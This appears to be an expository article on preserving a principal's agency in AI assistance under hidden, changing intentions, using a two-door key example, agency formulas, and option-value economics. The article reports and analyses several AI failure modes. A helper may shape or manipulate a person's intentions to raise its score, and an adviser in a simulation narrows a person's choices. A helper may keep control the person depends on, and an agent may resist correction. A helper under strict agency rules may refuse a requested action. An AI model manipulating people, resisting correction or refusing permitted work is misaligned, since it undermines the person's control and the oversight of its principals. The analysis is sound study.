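# Preserving a principal's agency in reinforcement learning when the principal's intentions are hidden and change

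## The problem of helping someone whose wants are hidden

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Usually a designer writes the scoring rule and the agent receives the score as it acts. The task is harder when the agent is a helper assisting a person, the principal, who knows what they want but whose wants the helper cannot see. The helper has to act anyway, sometimes irreversibly, and the principal's wants may change while it works. Preserving the principal's agency means, roughly, helping in a way that leaves the person able to steer what happens next.

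The problem took this form in September 2023 at the Agency Foundations Challenge, a two-week hackathon that asked participants to recast AI alignment problems as problems about human agency. The ideas behind it are older. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematical study of AI assistance to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) takes empowerment, its measure of an agent's influence over future states, from a 2005 paper. The problem also draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour.

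### States, actions and reward

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and yields a number called the reward. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook explains.

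The chapter's example is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out while the robot is searching, the robot has to be rescued and gets a reward of −3.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's policy might be to search whenever the charge is high and, when it is low, to recharge nine times in ten and search the tenth time. Policies differ in the return they bring, which is the sum of the rewards to come. Most work shrinks the later rewards in that sum by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that, in the account of *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), expresses how much future events lose their value with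 time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy. A fully charged robot that always waits stays fully charged and has the same small expected reward r at every step, so with γ = 0.9 the value of being fully charged is r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10r. Values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where E stands for the expected value. The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows. An agent that knows the values under the best policy can therefore act well by looking one step ahead.

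Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the task, outside the agent, so the agent cannot change it at will. They also assume that the agent receives the reward at each step. Both assumptions are harder to justify when the reward belongs to another person, because the helper may never receive the signal and its actions affect the person the signal comes from.

### Two players in one environment

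In the two-player version, the principal and helper act in the same environment, and the next state s′ follows the distribution P(s′ | s, a, h), where s is the current state, a is the principal's action and h is the helper's. The reward for each step is R(s, a, h; θ), where the parameter θ represents what the principal wants. It could be a destination, a shape to build, or a set of weights on speed, comfort and price. The principal knows θ and acts on it. The helper knows the general form of R and sees the state and the principal's actions, but cannot observe θ.

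Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define this fully for a human and a robot. The starting state and θ are drawn from a distribution that both players know. At every step the human moves first, the robot observes the move and responds, and the two actions together produce the next state. The team seeks a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of R. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead let both players act at the same time. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the helper learns the full true reward function after some delay, so the difficulty shifts to choosing what to do in the meantime.

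Since the helper cannot see θ, it has to work from a belief, a probability distribution over the values θ might have. After each of the principal's actions, the helper updates this belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that a principal with that θ would have acted this way, then rescales the results to sum to one. The helper therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process; the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the ordinary Markov decision process as the special case in which the agent observes the whole state. Planning under partial observability takes more computation because the helper has to consider the beliefs it might come to hold as well as the states it might reach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe exact solutions as intractable in general.

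In their game θ stays the same from start to finish. Lorxus (2025), in *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, counts this among the assumptions of the standard model that are much too strong, since people's wants shift with time and circumstance and can respond to whoever is helping them. Dropping the assumption means giving the parameter a time index. The helper then tries to maximise

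E[ R(s₀, a₀, h₀; θ₀) + γR(s₁, a₁, h₁; θ₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, h₂; θ₂) + … ]

and may base each action on everything it has observed so far, but never on θₜ directly. Its belief now has to absorb new evidence and also allow for the chance that θ has moved since the old evidence came in. Change in θ that the helper does not cause is drift. Change that the helper's own actions cause is influence.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which, each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. The assistant then learns what reward the two actions earned together, but cannot work out what a different response would have earned. The sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so preferences can change over time but not in response to what either player does. The paper proves that if preferences can react to earlier rounds,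 there are fundamental limits to how well any assistant can learn to help.

Their rounds share no physical state, so a bad response loses one round's reward and doesn't affect the next round. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use lasting states, but they hold the goal fixed within each window of steps. A very small example is enough to show how permanent mistakes interact with a principal who changes their mind halfway through.

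### A room with two doors and one key

A wall with two locked doors, one at the top and one at the bottom, divides a room, and there is only one key. The principal wants to reach a goal behind one of the doors, but the helper does not know which one. The wall, doors and key come from *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), a report written for that year's challenge. The option of handing over the key and the payoffs below are illustrative additions.

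Here θ has two possible values, top and bottom. Only the helper can reach the key. The helper can open the top door, open the bottom door, carry the key to the principal, or wait. Opening either door uses up the key, so the other door stays shut permanently. Carrying the key has a penalty of 0.1 for time and trouble. The principal receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and, if given the key, opens the right door. Let p be the helper's belief that the goal is behind the top door.

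| Helper's action | Goal behind top door | Goal behind bottom door | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open top door | 1 | 0 | p |
| Open bottom door | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Carry key to principal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The helper does better to hand over the key than to open a door when its confidence in its better guess is below 0.9, or more generally below 1 − c, where c is the penalty for carrying the key. At p = 0.6, it can expect 0.6 from opening the top door and 0.9 from handing over the key. At p = 0.97, it does better to open the door itself, provided that the 0.97 is accurate.

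### Acting on a wrong guess

That proviso matters. Suppose the helper's belief that its principal wants the top door is 0.97, but only seven in ten of the principals it meets want that door. Opening it then earns 0.7 on average, 0.2 less than carrying the key. Of every ten principals, seven get everything they wanted and three get nothing, and those three cannot recover because the key is gone. *AvE* (2020), a paper on assistance without goal inference, describes a common source of such errors. When the helper's model of how people behave is wrong, the helper infers the wrong goal, and both its assistance and the person's success suffer.

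Watching the principal for longer does not always repair the belief. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is the only correct move for the shape that the human has in mind. For the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally correct. The robot assumes that the human builds as if alone and makes no mistakes. When it sees a block at the side, it assigns that move a probability of 1 under the true shape and 1/2 under the other, so a belief b in the true shape rises only to

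b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If the robot's belief in the right shape starts at 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, which is still below one half, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would not have helped either, since that move fits only the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts with more than two thirds of its belief on the wrong shape, neither of the human's sensible moves can stop it.

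Drift makes matters worse because the helper's confidence may be justified when it acts but too high by the time the principal arrives. Suppose the helper correctly assigns probability 0.95 to the goal being behind the top door when it turns the key, and the goal switches sides with probability 0.1 before the principal gets there. The probability that the goal is behind the top door on arrival is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Opening the door looked better than carrying the key (0.95 against 0.9) but was worse (0.86 against 0.9). A principal holding the key could have followed the goal to the other side, as long as it moved before they opened a door.

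### Doing nothing

A helper that leaves the key where it is will never choose the wrong door. Both doors remain possible in principle, but the principal cannot reach the key and so cannot use either. The reward is 0 wherever the goal is, which is worse than choosing a door at random.

Training can easily produce such a helper. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021), the helper chooses whether to act, receives a reward when the other agent succeeds, and receives a penalty for acting. Under a rule like this, acting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success enough to offset the penalty. Penalties for mistakes have the same effect. If a designer subtracts 2 from the helper's reward for each wrong door, opening the top door is worth p − 2(1 − p), and a helper that cannot carry the key will not move until its confidence in one of the doors exceeds two thirds.

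Waiting makes sense when it brings information soon enough. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a helper that watches for two steps and then opens the right door with certainty has an expected return of 0.95², or about 0.90, the same as carrying the key immediately. If it watches for three steps, the return falls to 0.86. But the helper learns from watching only if the principal has a reason to act differently under the two goals, and a principal standing at a locked wall without a key may have no such reason. The block-building task starts with the same difficulty, because the first block is the correct move for either shape and the robot learns nothing from seeing it.

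Carrying the key is a good action whichever door the principal wants, and it remains one if the principal's wants change on the way. *AvE* gives a similar example outside the grid, in which a person is trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot can clear a path without knowing where the person is going, and it need not carry them to a destination it has guessed. This kind of help works only if the principal can turn the key, and a helper that knows the goal wastes 0.1 by handing the key over. Nothing in the table rewards the helper for leaving the decision with the principal. It hands over the key because its belief and the carrying cost favour doing so, and with a cost of 0.5 it would open the more likely door itself on the slightest evidence.

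## What it means to preserve a person's agency

Before a helper can leave decisions with the principal, its designer has to define what the helper should preserve. *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2024) proposes the person's agency, meaning the ability to choose goals that serve one's own well-being and to achieve them in future. This is separate from whether the person likes what the helper has just done. Following the philosophers Amartya Sen and Philip Pettit, the paper requires that nobody else dominates the person and that the person has the means to reach the goals they choose.

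### From goals to a formula

The formal definition begins with a set of k goals that a person might pursue. A function f measures how much each goal gᵢ contributes to the person's agency at time t, and the person's total agency is the sum over all the goals:

Fₜ = Σᵢ f(gᵢ, t)

A second function, K, gives the total after an action a:

K(Fₜ, a) = Σᵢ f(gᵢ, t+1) = Fₜ₊₁

In a plain total, a gain on one goal can hide the loss of another. Mitelut and colleagues therefore multiply each term by a factor Uᵢ(a). The factor is 1 if the goal's contribution has held steady or grown, and ζᵢ (zeta) if it has shrunk:

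K′(Fₜ, a) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) · f(gᵢ, t+1)

The designer can set ζᵢ to any value, and a value of minus infinity means that the helper may not reduce any option at all. When an action affects several people, the sum runs over each person's goals. The helper adds this agency term to the ordinary reward R(a) and picks the action with the best total. (The 2023 version of the argument puts "argmin" in front of the total, but more reward and more agency are both improvements, so the rule makes sense only as a maximum.)

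In the room with two doors, let f be 1 for a goal that the principal could reach by trying and 0 otherwise. While the key is out of the principal's reach, both goals score 0. Opening the top door raises the total to 1. Carrying the key to the principal raises it to 2, because they could now reach either goal, though not both. Handing over the key is now better than opening the top door, even if the helper is certain that the principal wants that door. Handing over the key brings 0.9 in reward and 2 in agency, while opening the door brings 1 in each. Waiting leaves both goals at 0 and incurs no penalty, because neither score has fallen.

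When ζ is negative, the formula gives worse damage a better score, because ζ multiplies whatever is left of the option. Suppose the principal already holds the key, so that f is 1 for both goals, and ζ is −1. If the helper damages the bottom lock so that it works half the time, f falls to 0.5 and that goal contributes −0.5. If the helper seals the door permanently, f falls to 0 and the goal contributes 0. A penalty on the size of the drop, f(gᵢ, t) − f(gᵢ, t+1), would avoid this and would fit the paper's aim of penalising actions that deplete agency. The definition also doesn't specify how to compute f, for which other researchers use measures of the states or goals a person can reach.

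### Intent, autonomy, welfare and the feeling of control

A person can get exactly what they currently intend and still lose agency. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, illustrates this with a dispute between Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall. Bramhall asked whether someone deciding about a game of tennis is unfree if another person has secretly closed the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the door is no obstacle until the person wants to play. Isaiah Berlin rejected this in the twentieth century, because a prisoner could then become free by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit expresses Hobbes's view as a formula. Given two options A and B, a person is more likely to be free the smaller this sum is:

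P(A) · P(interference if A) + P(B) · P(interference if B)

Suppose a helper has locked door B and left door A open. If a person is equally likely to want either door, the probability that their intention is frustrated is 0.5. If the helper persuades them to want only A, that probability drops to 0, even though door B is still locked. A helper that counts only frustrated intentions would therefore treat the persuasion as an improvement.

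Agency concerns what a person can bring about, whereas autonomy concerns how they come to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes one view of liberty as a matter of how many doors are open, and another as a matter of going through the right doors for the right reasons. A compulsive gambler who could go elsewhere, but goes to the casino because of a craving they would rather be rid of, has agency but lacks autonomy. The two ideas overlap in some definitions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future "willfully" by acting on one's environment. Under this definition, a spasm from Parkinson's disease is not an exercise of agency, because the person's own values don't drive the movement.

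A principal can still feel in control after losing control. For example, the principal may pull a lever and see a door open, even though the helper is working the lock remotely and would have opened the door anyway.

A person's welfare can also be high while their agency is low. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who depends on her husband's goodwill. Her husband is like a doorkeeper who leaves every door open because he is fond of the person inside. Pettit argues that if goodwill were enough for freedom, people could free themselves by flattering the doorkeeper, which is absurd. He therefore requires the chance of interference to stay low even if the doorkeeper turned hostile.

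A helper that keeps the key and opens either door on request is in the same position as the doorkeeper. The principal may be content and can reach both goals, but only while the helper stays willing. The verbal definition of agency rules this out as domination. The formula rules it out only if f also measures what the principal could reach if the helper were unwilling.

### Why serving a person's intent may not protect their agency

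Biology, upbringing and other people all shape what a person wants, and an AI system that advises the person or selects what they see can too. Mitelut and colleagues begin from the premise that intentions have causes. They argue against the common view that an AI system is aligned if it does what people intend or would approve of, which treats human judgement as a fixed standard outside the system.

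Their next premise is that people have no dependable defence against such shaping. They argue that humans evolved a feeling of being in control, which was a good enough guide for most of history because acting on one's intentions tended to serve one's well-being. But people cannot tell from this feeling where an intention came from. They add that machine learning is getting better at predicting people's choices, perhaps eventually from brain recordings, and that being predictable in itself reduces a person's power. This last claim is doubtful, because a helper that predicts the principal will choose the top door does not close the bottom one by predicting it. Prediction is dangerous mainly because the helper can use it to work out which kinds of influence will succeed.

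*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence about how well people detect a loss of control, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. Where disempowerment had actually occurred, the share was above the baseline when the user's picture of reality had become distorted, but substantially below it when the distortion affected the user's value judgements or actions. Users therefore seem to object to some losses of control and miss others. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and the study had no ratings of alternative replies for comparison.

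The remaining premise is that a system that scores well when outcomes match a person's intentions can improve the match by changing either the outcomes or the intentions. When the original goal is hard to achieve, changing the intention may be easier. Over many interactions, the person could come to want things that are easy to provide and lose the options that those wants do not require. This could happen even if the system never lied, sought power or misunderstood anyone, and it would match the person's intentions throughout. The paper concludes that a helper should evaluate agency separately from reward.

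In 2023 they went further and claimed that systems aligned only with intent were guaranteed to reduce human agency. The premises do not support that, because they show only that the objective permits a bad outcome. Whether a given system reaches that outcome depends on how people train it and what it can influence. The premises do support the more cautious claim in the 2024 version, that alignment with intent is insufficient and that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for".

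### A simulation with four actions

To show how the loss could happen, Mitelut and colleagues simulated a human-like agent that repeatedly picks one of four actions. The actions pay off with different probabilities but have the same long-run value, just as a 50% chance of 2 is worth the same as a 25% chance of 4, so at first no policy is better than any other. The agent learns by temporal differences, moving its expectation part of the way towards each result. The values of the four actions also drift at random.

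An AI adviser then works out which action is best and recommends it, which slightly raises that action's value. The increase is 1/200 the size of the random changes. Over an episode of 10,000 steps, the agent came to choose one of the four actions almost every time. Across 100 episodes, most of the reward came from a single action, and the total reward was much larger than without the adviser. Freezing the adviser's knowledge of the agent's values at the start, a remedy others had proposed for recommender systems that polarise their users, gave similar results.

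Even a nudge of 1/200 can matter, because nudges in one direction add up while random changes largely cancel out. If the random changes are independent, 10,000 of them typically move a value by about 100 times the size of one change, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. Ten thousand nudges to the same action move its value by 50 times the size of one random change, always upwards. An action that gets ahead also attracts more recommendations and therefore more nudges. An adviser with frozen knowledge would not respond to the new lead, but it would keep pushing in the same direction, which may be why freezing its knowledge helped so little.

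The simulation shows that a system that knows exactly what someone values, and has no aims of its own, can narrow what that person does while increasing their reward. A designer who looked only at reward would call the adviser a success. But the nudge was built into the simulation, so the result cannot show whether a system trained to serve intentions would start nudging people, or how quickly real people would respond.

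It is also unclear whether the simulated person lost agency under the paper's own definition. All four actions remain available, but the adviser has made one of them more rewarding, and the agent chooses it. In the room, this would be like leaving both doors usable but making the route to the top one so pleasant that the principal never takes the other. The person has lost three of four options if f measures what they are at all likely to do, but none if it measures what they could do.

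A drawing in the same work shows a more literal loss. A mouse lives in a grid whose squares hold food, company, danger and the unknown. An AI system that optimises the mouse's rewards removes the harmful square, then others, until the mouse has only the minimum it needs to survive.

### Would a helper that learned human values protect choice?

In an online forum discussion of the argument, one reader objected that wanting to have choices is itself a typical human value. An AI system that learned human values would learn this one too, so the reader saw no need for a separate theory of agency. In the room example, suppose the principal values having the decision at 0.05, on top of whatever lies behind the door. Carrying the key is then worth 0.95, and the helper needs more than 95% confidence before opening a door itself is the better option. The helper therefore protects the choice to the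 extent that the principal values it.

The paper replies that agency needs priority, probably outside the ordinary optimisation, or pressure from other objectives will erode it. It adds that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can erode. Both points apply to the example. At 97% confidence the helper still opens the door, because the expected reward outweighs the extra 0.05. And if the helper can talk the principal out of caring about the decision, the 0.05 disappears, along with the protection it gave. The objector could answer that people also value not being talked out of their values, but this works only if the helper judges its conduct by the values people held before it influenced them.

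Giving agency absolute priority creates a different problem. Suppose the principal holds the key and asks the helper to open the top door. Opening it uses up the key and puts the bottom goal out of reach, so a helper with ζ set to minus infinity must refuse. Almost any useful action closes some option. A softer penalty lets the helper comply, but then a large enough reward can outweigh agency again. Flexible values also complicate the separate agency term, since somebody still has to decide which goals belong in the sum. There is a good case against measuring success by wants that the helper may have altered, but a weaker one for treating agency as different in kind from other human values.

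Another forum participant suggested having the AI follow instructions, check that it has understood them, and never change a person's intentions on purpose. This avoids having to work out what people truly want. But it might not stop the adviser in the simulation from affecting people's values, since that effect could be a by-product of giving good recommendations.

Better assistants may not automatically give more support to a person's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues scored 25 language models on six behaviours, using 3,000 simulated user queries. In one set of queries, the user has an unusual priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money, and a model scores well if it respects the priority. In another, the user asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer, so a model that simply obeys scores badly.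 Support for agency was low to moderate overall, and neither greater capability nor training in instruction-following consistently improved it. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation.

Other language models assigned these scores, using rubrics that the researchers themselves do not consider objective. The scores also describe only how models respond to a query, so they do not show that a person lost control of their life. The tested models had not learned human values in the full sense that the objection assumes. The results are evidence against relying on ordinary assistant training to protect agency, but they do not settle the stronger form of the objection.

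### Whose agency counts

In the room example, the designer tells the helper which figure is the principal, but elsewhere the helper may have to work this out. A commenter in the forum discussions pointed out that identifying the agents in a part of the physical world is an unsolved problem, and worried that a system told to promote agency might produce an imitation of it. This could happen under the formula because it adds up agency across individuals. A helper that wrongly counts a simple program as an individual could install one able to open both doors and credit itself with 2 points of agency, while the principal gained nothing. Sturgeon and colleagues restrict their definition to human beings, which is enough for testing a chatbot with one known user, but a robot in a shared house would still need to know which resident it is serving.

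People's options can also conflict. In an example from the same discussions, one person wants to build a house on a field and another wants the field to stay as it is. Both outcomes are possible now, but building on the field or protecting it would rule one out. With finite penalties, the formula allows one person's gain to offset the other's loss. With infinite penalties, it forbids both actions, and the field stays in dispute. The participant who raised the case expected the AI to guide the two towards a negotiated settlement, such as another site for the house. If there is no other site, somebody has to decide whose goal should give way, and the definition of agency provides no method for deciding.

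## Why keeping options open has value

Economists can explain why options are worth having without treating freedom or agency as good in itself. People are often unsure what they will want later, which gives them a reason to keep more than one option available. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this idea into a theory of menus, which are sets of items from which a person will later pick one. Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak in the evening and so may prefer to keep both available.

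### Choosing between menus

Kreps's theory begins with a person's ranking of menus and assumes that it satisfies a few axioms. The person can compare any two menus, and someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, which is what "preference for flexibility" means. If adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to any larger menu that contains it does not help either. For example, if a second top door beside the first is worth nothing to the principal, it is still worth nothing when the wall also has a bottom door.

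Kreps's axioms leave out the usual assumption that a menu is exactly as good as its best item. Under that assumption, a diner who ranks steak above salad gains nothing when salad is added to a menu that has steak. The axioms allow the menu with both to be better than a menu with either dish alone.

For a finite set of items, Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when a formula of the following kind describes it:

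U(A) = Σₛ P(s) · maxₓ u(x, s), where x ranges over the items in menu A

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, P(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with that taste. The person will pick the best item for the taste they turn out to have, so the menu is worth the expected value of that item. In the room, suppose the principal will want the top door with probability p and the bottom door otherwise, and that the door they want is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. A menu with both doors is then worth p + (1 − p) = 1, while a menu with only the top door is worth p.

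Keeping the menu is never worse than committing to one item now, provided that keeping it is free and the person will choose well. Under each possible taste, the best item on the menu is at least as good as any item fixed in advance, so the same holds on average:

E[max u] ≥ max E[u]

The two sides are equal when one item is best under every possible taste. In the room, the gap is 0.5 when the doors are equally likely, 0.05 when one door has probability 0.95, and 0 when the goal is certain.

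A helper could not form a full belief about the principal from menu choices alone. Suppose the principal would give up 0.2 to keep the bottom door available. They may see a 20% chance of wanting it at a value of 1, or a 10% chance at a value of 2. Sadowski (2013) notes in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard versions of the theory cannot distinguish these cases. He distinguishes them by letting the ranking of menus depend on observable circumstances. Ahn and Sarver instead combine the ranking with what people later choose from the menu, so the missing probability comes from how often the principal uses the bottom door.

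### Irreversible decisions and quasi-option value

In Kreps's theory, people are uncertain about their own tastes. Environmental economists found a similar result for uncertainty about the world. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and better information will arrive later. They found that a planner who ignores the coming information will make irreversible choices too readily, and they called the value this planner overlooks quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion.

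*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) shows how this works with a two-period model. Suppose, for illustration, that developing a piece of land in the first period earns 1 immediately. In the second period, developed land is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while undeveloped land is worth 0. Developing now therefore has an expected value of 1 + 6 − 4 = 3. A planner who replaces the uncertain second-period benefit with its average of 2 expects only 2 from waiting, and so develops now.

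If the planner will learn the true benefit before the second period, waiting is worth 6, because they would then develop only in the good case. Averaging undervalued waiting by 4, which is the quasi-option value. A notional tax of 4 on early development would make even a planner who averages choose correctly. But a large enough immediate benefit can justify an irreversible step. If developing now earned 5 instead of 1, it would be worth 7 in total, more than the 6 from waiting, so the planner should develop.

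Keeping options open has value only when the decision is irreversible, its results are uncertain and the planner can learn more, as the OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The case for some early development is stronger when information comes only from development, as in Fisher and Hanemann's example of oil exploration, where drilling a test well may be the only way to find out what a field contains. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning does not favour caution for decision-makers who strongly prefer to spread benefits evenly over time.

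### The calculation for a fixed goal

In the room, the principal already knows which door they want, so the helper can leave the decision to them without having to learn which door it is. With the payoffs given earlier, delivering the key is better whenever its cost c is below 1 − p, where p is the helper's confidence in the likelier door. At p = 0.95, the cost must be below 0.05. This threshold scales with the value of the goal. If reaching the goal were worth 10, delivery at the same confidence would be better at any cost below 0.5.

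The quasi-option value of keeping both doors possible is 1 − p, which is never negative, but the net advantage of delivery is 1 − p − c, which can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann accuse the economist A. Myrick Freeman of confusing these two quantities in the case of land development. A related dispute is whether quasi-option value is equivalent to the "option value" that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in investment theory. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) argues that it is, but *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* identifies flaws in the proof. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) explains that quasi-option value measures the value of learning if one waits, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck measure gives the net value of waiting.

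The calculation assumes that the principal never opens the wrong door. If they open the right one with probability r, delivering the key is worth r − c. With r = 0.97 and p = 0.95, delivery is worthwhile only if c, the penalty for carrying the key, is less than 0.02. If the principal's intentions change over time, p has to refer to the moment the principal arrives.

### Does maximising expected reward already protect options?

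A helper with a correct belief and a correct model of the principal's future choices needs no separate agency objective, because it already gives options their proper value as a means to reward. Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about quasi-option value. They agree with Freeman that it is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it, since an analyst who accounts correctly for future information has already included it.

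*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* proves a version of this for a helper that will learn the true reward function at some random later time. The helper's expected return is the sum of the reward it collects before that time, averaged over all the reward functions it considers possible, and its ability to earn reward from the state it has reached, under whichever function turns out to be true. The second part follows from maximising expected reward, so designers don't have to add it to the objective.

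If the helper has the same probability q of learning the reward at every step, it can plan as though it were in an ordinary Markov decision process with this reward for each state:

R′(s) = (1 − q) · E[R(s)] + q · E[V*(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best value attainable from state s under a given reward function, and the discount factor becomes (1 − q)γ. The more likely the helper is to learn the reward soon, the more weight it puts on being ready for any of the possible reward functions. A helper that will never learn more maximises average reward.

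Suppose the helper in the room holds the key, and at each step the principal names the goal with probability q. With γ = 0.95, waiting for the answer is worth

0.95q / (1 − 0.95(1 − q)).

This comes to 0.90 when q = 0.5 and 0.66 when q = 0.1. A helper that is 80% confident in the top door should wait if q is 0.5 and open the door if q is 0.1.

The theorem concerns the helper's own ability to achieve goals, and the helper in this example preserves both options by keeping the key to itself. The paper warns that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it to better pursue its current objective. A helper that maximises expected reward can therefore keep options open without leaving them under the principal's control. To protect that control, the reward function would have to include whatever the principal loses by depending on the helper.

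When the helper's model is right, adding an agency bonus can reduce the principal's reward. At p = 0.97 and c = 0.1, the helper opens the top door, for an expected reward of 0.97. A bonus of 0.1 for delivery would make it hand over the key instead, which lowers the expected reward to 0.9. Unless the principal values having the decision for its own sake, the bonus counts the same benefit twice.

### When the helper's model is wrong

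A helper's belief may be wrong because its sources of evidence rest on bad assumptions. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Inferring her preference from her words gives high confidence that she prefers toast, while inferring it from her behaviour gives high confidence that she prefers cake, so at least one of these inferences is wrong despite the high confidence.

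Combining the two methods' estimates with Bayes' rule can make things worse. Suppose each method assigns 97% to its top-ranked dish, 0.01% to the other's and 3% to soup, which Alice has never mentioned or eaten. Multiplying and rescaling these numbers gives soup a probability of 82%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose using a broader distribution over possible rewards when sources conflict. A helper that maximises expected reward under this distribution has more reason to keep options open and to ask before closing one. But if the distribution is too broad, the helper may do nothing at all. If it trusts whatever its sources agree on, it has little protection when they agree on something undesirable.

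This remedy partly supports the objection, because a better belief can protect options without a new objective. But it works only if the helper has some sign of its mistake, such as a visible conflict between sources. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) cites earlier findings that even slightly misspecified rewards can lead to directly harmful behaviour, and develops a form of assistance that does not infer a reward.

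The helper's model may also omit a goal. Ahn and Sarver characterise people who overlook some of their own possible tastes and discover them only when they choose. Suppose the key also opens a hatch in the floor that one principal in ten wants to use, but the helper has never considered that goal. The helper assigns probability 0.92 to the top door and 0.08 to the bottom one, so with c = 0.1 it opens the top door. If those probabilities are right for the other nine principals, opening the top door earns 0.83 on average, while delivering the key earns 0.9. Bayes' rule cannot correct the mistake, because evidence never raises a probability of zero. An agency measure based on what the key can physically open would count the hatch even if nobody had thought of it as a goal.

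The helper may also wrongly assume that the principal is not changing. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot assists a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among actions while still learning their payoffs. Across 100,000 simulated runs, assistance reduced the losses of most kinds of learner when the robot modelled their learning correctly. When the robot assumed that the person already knew the best action and deviated from it only by random mistakes, its assistance could be worse than none. The simulated people changed their minds as they learned, while their underlying reward stayed the same. Ignoring drift in the reward itself creates a similar risk, since the helper treats old choices as evidence of a settled preference.

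Even a helper with a correct model can plan badly, because the planning problem is intractable and practical systems can only approximate a solution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues noted in 2021 that the available methods for maximising reward under uncertainty required a lot of computation and worked only where preserving options was not a concern. A helper that plans with average rewards will make the same mistake as the land planner who used averages. An agency term can then correct the mistake, as the notional tax does for the planner, but a term of the wrong size will make the helper too cautious or not cautious enough.

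*Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends that systems give more priority to a person's future options as their confidence in that person's preferences falls. This helps when the system recognises its uncertainty, but a helper that is wrongly 97% sure would do little to protect those options. Leaving the final action to the principal offers more protection. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out that a system acting in someone's place must be more risk-averse than one giving advice, because an adviser can rely on the person to reject a bad suggestion. For example, a helper that hands over the key but recommends the wrong door may do no damage, because the principal can still choose a different door.

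### When fewer options are better

People sometimes prefer a smaller menu. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, a person prefers a vegetarian lunch when thinking about it in the morning but knows that they will crave a hamburger at noon. They may choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the temptation. The paper represents the value of a menu as

U(A) = maxₓ [u(x) + v(x)] − max_y v(y), where x and y range over the items in menu A

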